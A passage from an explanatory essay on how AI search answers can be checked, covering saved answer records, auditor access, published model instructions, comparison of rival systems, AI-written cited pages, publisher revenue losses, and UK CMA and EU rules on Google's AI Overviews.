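To report an AI answer as precisely as a passage in a printed book, a reader would need a saved copy with the exact question, the time, the model version and the cited pages. A permanent link on the company's own site would be more convincing than a screenshot, which is easy to fake. Some chatbots offer sharing links that partly meet this need.

The record has to include the cited pages because they can change too. Sielinski's software calculated a checksum for the text of each cited page it could read. A checksum is a short code that changes if the text does, so comparing the codes from two runs shows whether the page changed between them. Without a record of the pages, an auditor can't tell whether a model invented a claim or the page used to contain it.

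Records could also help after somebody discovers an error. A company can correct its future answers at once, while a publisher can't change the books already on people's shelves. But people who received the old answer will go on believing it unless the company has a record of who they are and tells them. Keeping such records puts their privacy at risk, because the records also show who asked about which illness.

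Auditors could do much better with a company's cooperation. Official access might let them pose as different kinds of users without disguising their software, and study a random sample of real answers with names and personal details removed. The sample would cover questions auditors would never think to ask. But the company would choose how to draw it, so an independent party would have to check that it was random.

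### Published instructions

A model receives the same instructions before each conversation, so one text can affect millions of different answers. If a company published these instructions, every user would again depend on a text that others could read, and *n* would be large. One person who found an instruction to favour a product could warn everyone without collecting and comparing answers. Publishing the instructions would have been useful with Grok, where changes to them caused two scandals.

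The published instructions would have to be the ones in use. An auditor could test this roughly by giving the same model those instructions and comparing its answers with the public service's. A persistent difference in one direction would suggest that something was missing from the published version, though search results or memory could also cause it.

Publishing a model's instructions wouldn't reveal slant from other causes. A model can learn a slant in training, and a search system can favour certain websites, without any written instruction to do so. Even when the slant does come from the instructions, they can be too vague to reveal it. For example, the effect of telling a model to prefer "reliable sources" depends on which sources the company treats as reliable.

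### Comparing rival systems

An unusual answer is easier to recognise when other systems have answered the same question. Allaham and Diakopoulos used software to estimate what share of each service's cited pages were AI-written. The estimates were 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Copilot's figure would be hard to judge alone, but the other services answered the same questions with a much smaller share of AI-written pages.

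Comparing rival AI systems works less well when they share a fault, which may happen because they learn from the same text or retrieve the same pages. In Sielinski's ten-minute runs, for example, Runner's World was the most cited site on both Gemini and Perplexity. If its review of a shoe were wrong, both systems might repeat the mistake, and a reader could take their agreement as confirmation when it came from a single source.

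### Pages that AI wrote

Checking an answer also requires sources worth comparing it with. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and the answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 3,056 of those, about 16%, as AI-written.

The true share may well be higher. When the researchers tested Pangram on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, it missed 31.4%. If it missed the same share of the AI-written pages among those cited, and flagged almost no human-written ones, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-written. This estimate is rough because the 105 articles may include some written by humans and may not resemble the cited pages.

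A web page that a reader opens to check a claim about the tablet may itself be an AI answer to somebody else's question. The reader has then reached another summary, still one or more steps away from the trial. AI-written pages aren't necessarily false, and people write plenty of bad pages too. But if the same mistake appears on several AI-written pages, opening more of them will make the reader more confident in it.

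Blocking a few bad websites wouldn't remove most of the AI-written pages. The 25 most cited sites, which include Wikipedia and government sites, accounted for 23.8% of all citations but only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. The rest were spread across many less frequently cited sites. Readers are unlikely to know these sites' reputations, so they can't easily use a site's name as a warning.

### Who pays for the sources?

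Publishers supply many of the pages that readers and auditors need, and they lose money when people read an AI answer instead. Xu and colleagues found that at least 50.6% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews carried display ads, which earn nothing if nobody visits. Google's own ads still appeared on the results pages, sometimes above the Overview.

Xu and colleagues also cite losses reported elsewhere. In a survey of premium publishers by Digital Content Next, a trade association, the median publisher's visits from Google search fell by 10% in a year. The music site Stereogum blamed Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue. The travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%.

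The survey figure is consistent with the experiment in which Overviews cut clicks by about 38%. If a quarter of a site's Google visits came from searches that now show an Overview, the site would lose 9.5% of its Google visits. The Planet D's 90% fall is harder to explain, because even a site that got all its visits from such searches would lose only 38% at the average rate. Overviews may have affected The Planet D unusually strongly, but other causes probably contributed.

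These losses could weaken checking as well as the supply of sources, because publishers employ many of the people who check. Journalists helped expose censored translations, and journalists from public broadcasters rated the answers in the EBU's study of AI and news. Fewer journalists would lower *s* in the formula, because a private reader who finds a mistake has no newspaper to report it in.

### What the UK requires of Google

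New British rules on Google's AI answers came into force on 3 December 2026. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* imposed them on 3 June and gave Google six months to prepare. The rules require Google to:

- let publishers keep their content out of its AI answers and AI training, without pushing them down the ordinary search results as a penalty
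- tell publishers how people engage with their content in AI search features
- take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, and give users a clear way to reach it
- publish an explanation of how it ensures and measures the factuality of AI answers in search.

British rules give Google until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages. Google plans to offer its opt-out worldwide, according to Stan (2026) in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, but the rules apply only to what people in the UK see.

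The opt-out could help publishers bargain for payment, which is one of the CMA's aims, but it could also make the answers worse. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' software more often than sites with misinformation do. If good publishers withdraw and Google doesn't pay them to return, its answers will have to rely more on the sites that remain.

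The duty to explain factuality comes closest to helping readers, but it sets no maximum error rate. In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA accepts that AI answers can't always be completely accurate. It expects Google to describe how it monitors attribution and deals with factual errors. Google may leave out commercial information if publishing it could significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but it must tell the CMA what it left out and why.

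Google must also report to the CMA on how it has complied. The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets 3 January 2027 as the deadline for the first report. The notice doesn't require Google to audit its compliance, but the report must include the methods and results of any internal or external audits it has done. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary of the report or a version without confidential material.

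Publishers could check answers about their own articles very well, since they know the articles and have a reason to complain. But the CMA expects them to get data on how often AI features show their content and how often people click on it, not the text of the answers. A newspaper might learn that 50,000 answers cited its article without seeing any of those answers.

Some organisations wanted a special procedure for complaints about attribution. The CMA found no convincing case for one at this stage, according to its reasons for the decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google must still explain how publishers can flag inaccurate or missing attribution, according to the CMA's later summary, *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

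| What collective checking needs | What the British rules provide |
|---|---|
| Stable records of answers | Nothing |
| Access for auditors | Reports to the CMA, which can demand evidence, but no access for outside researchers |
| Published instructions | A general explanation of how Google uses content and measures factuality |
| Comparison of rival systems | Nothing, because the rules cover only Google |
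| Sources that survive | An opt-out, data on clicks and a stronger position in negotiations |

### The European Union's inquiry

In December 2025, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, began investigating Google's use of publishers' content. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Commission would examine whether Google pays publishers too little or sets unfair conditions for keeping their content out of AI answers. The investigation also covers possible harm to rival AI developers. Such investigations have no legal deadline, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*.

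The Commission has since asked publishers whether Google's opt-out is useful to them, with replies due by 28 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). The case was still open at the end of October, when five French publishing and digital marketing groups added a complaint about the AI answers Google had launched in France in July. Their public statement gave no figures for lost traffic (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The investigation could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide revenue.

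The EU has already fined Google €460 million in a separate decision about its search business, but Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, reports that the findings don't cover AI Overviews. The open investigation does cover them, but it concerns payment, consent and competition. A ruling against Google might keep more publishers in business without giving anyone a better way to check whether Google's answers are accurate.
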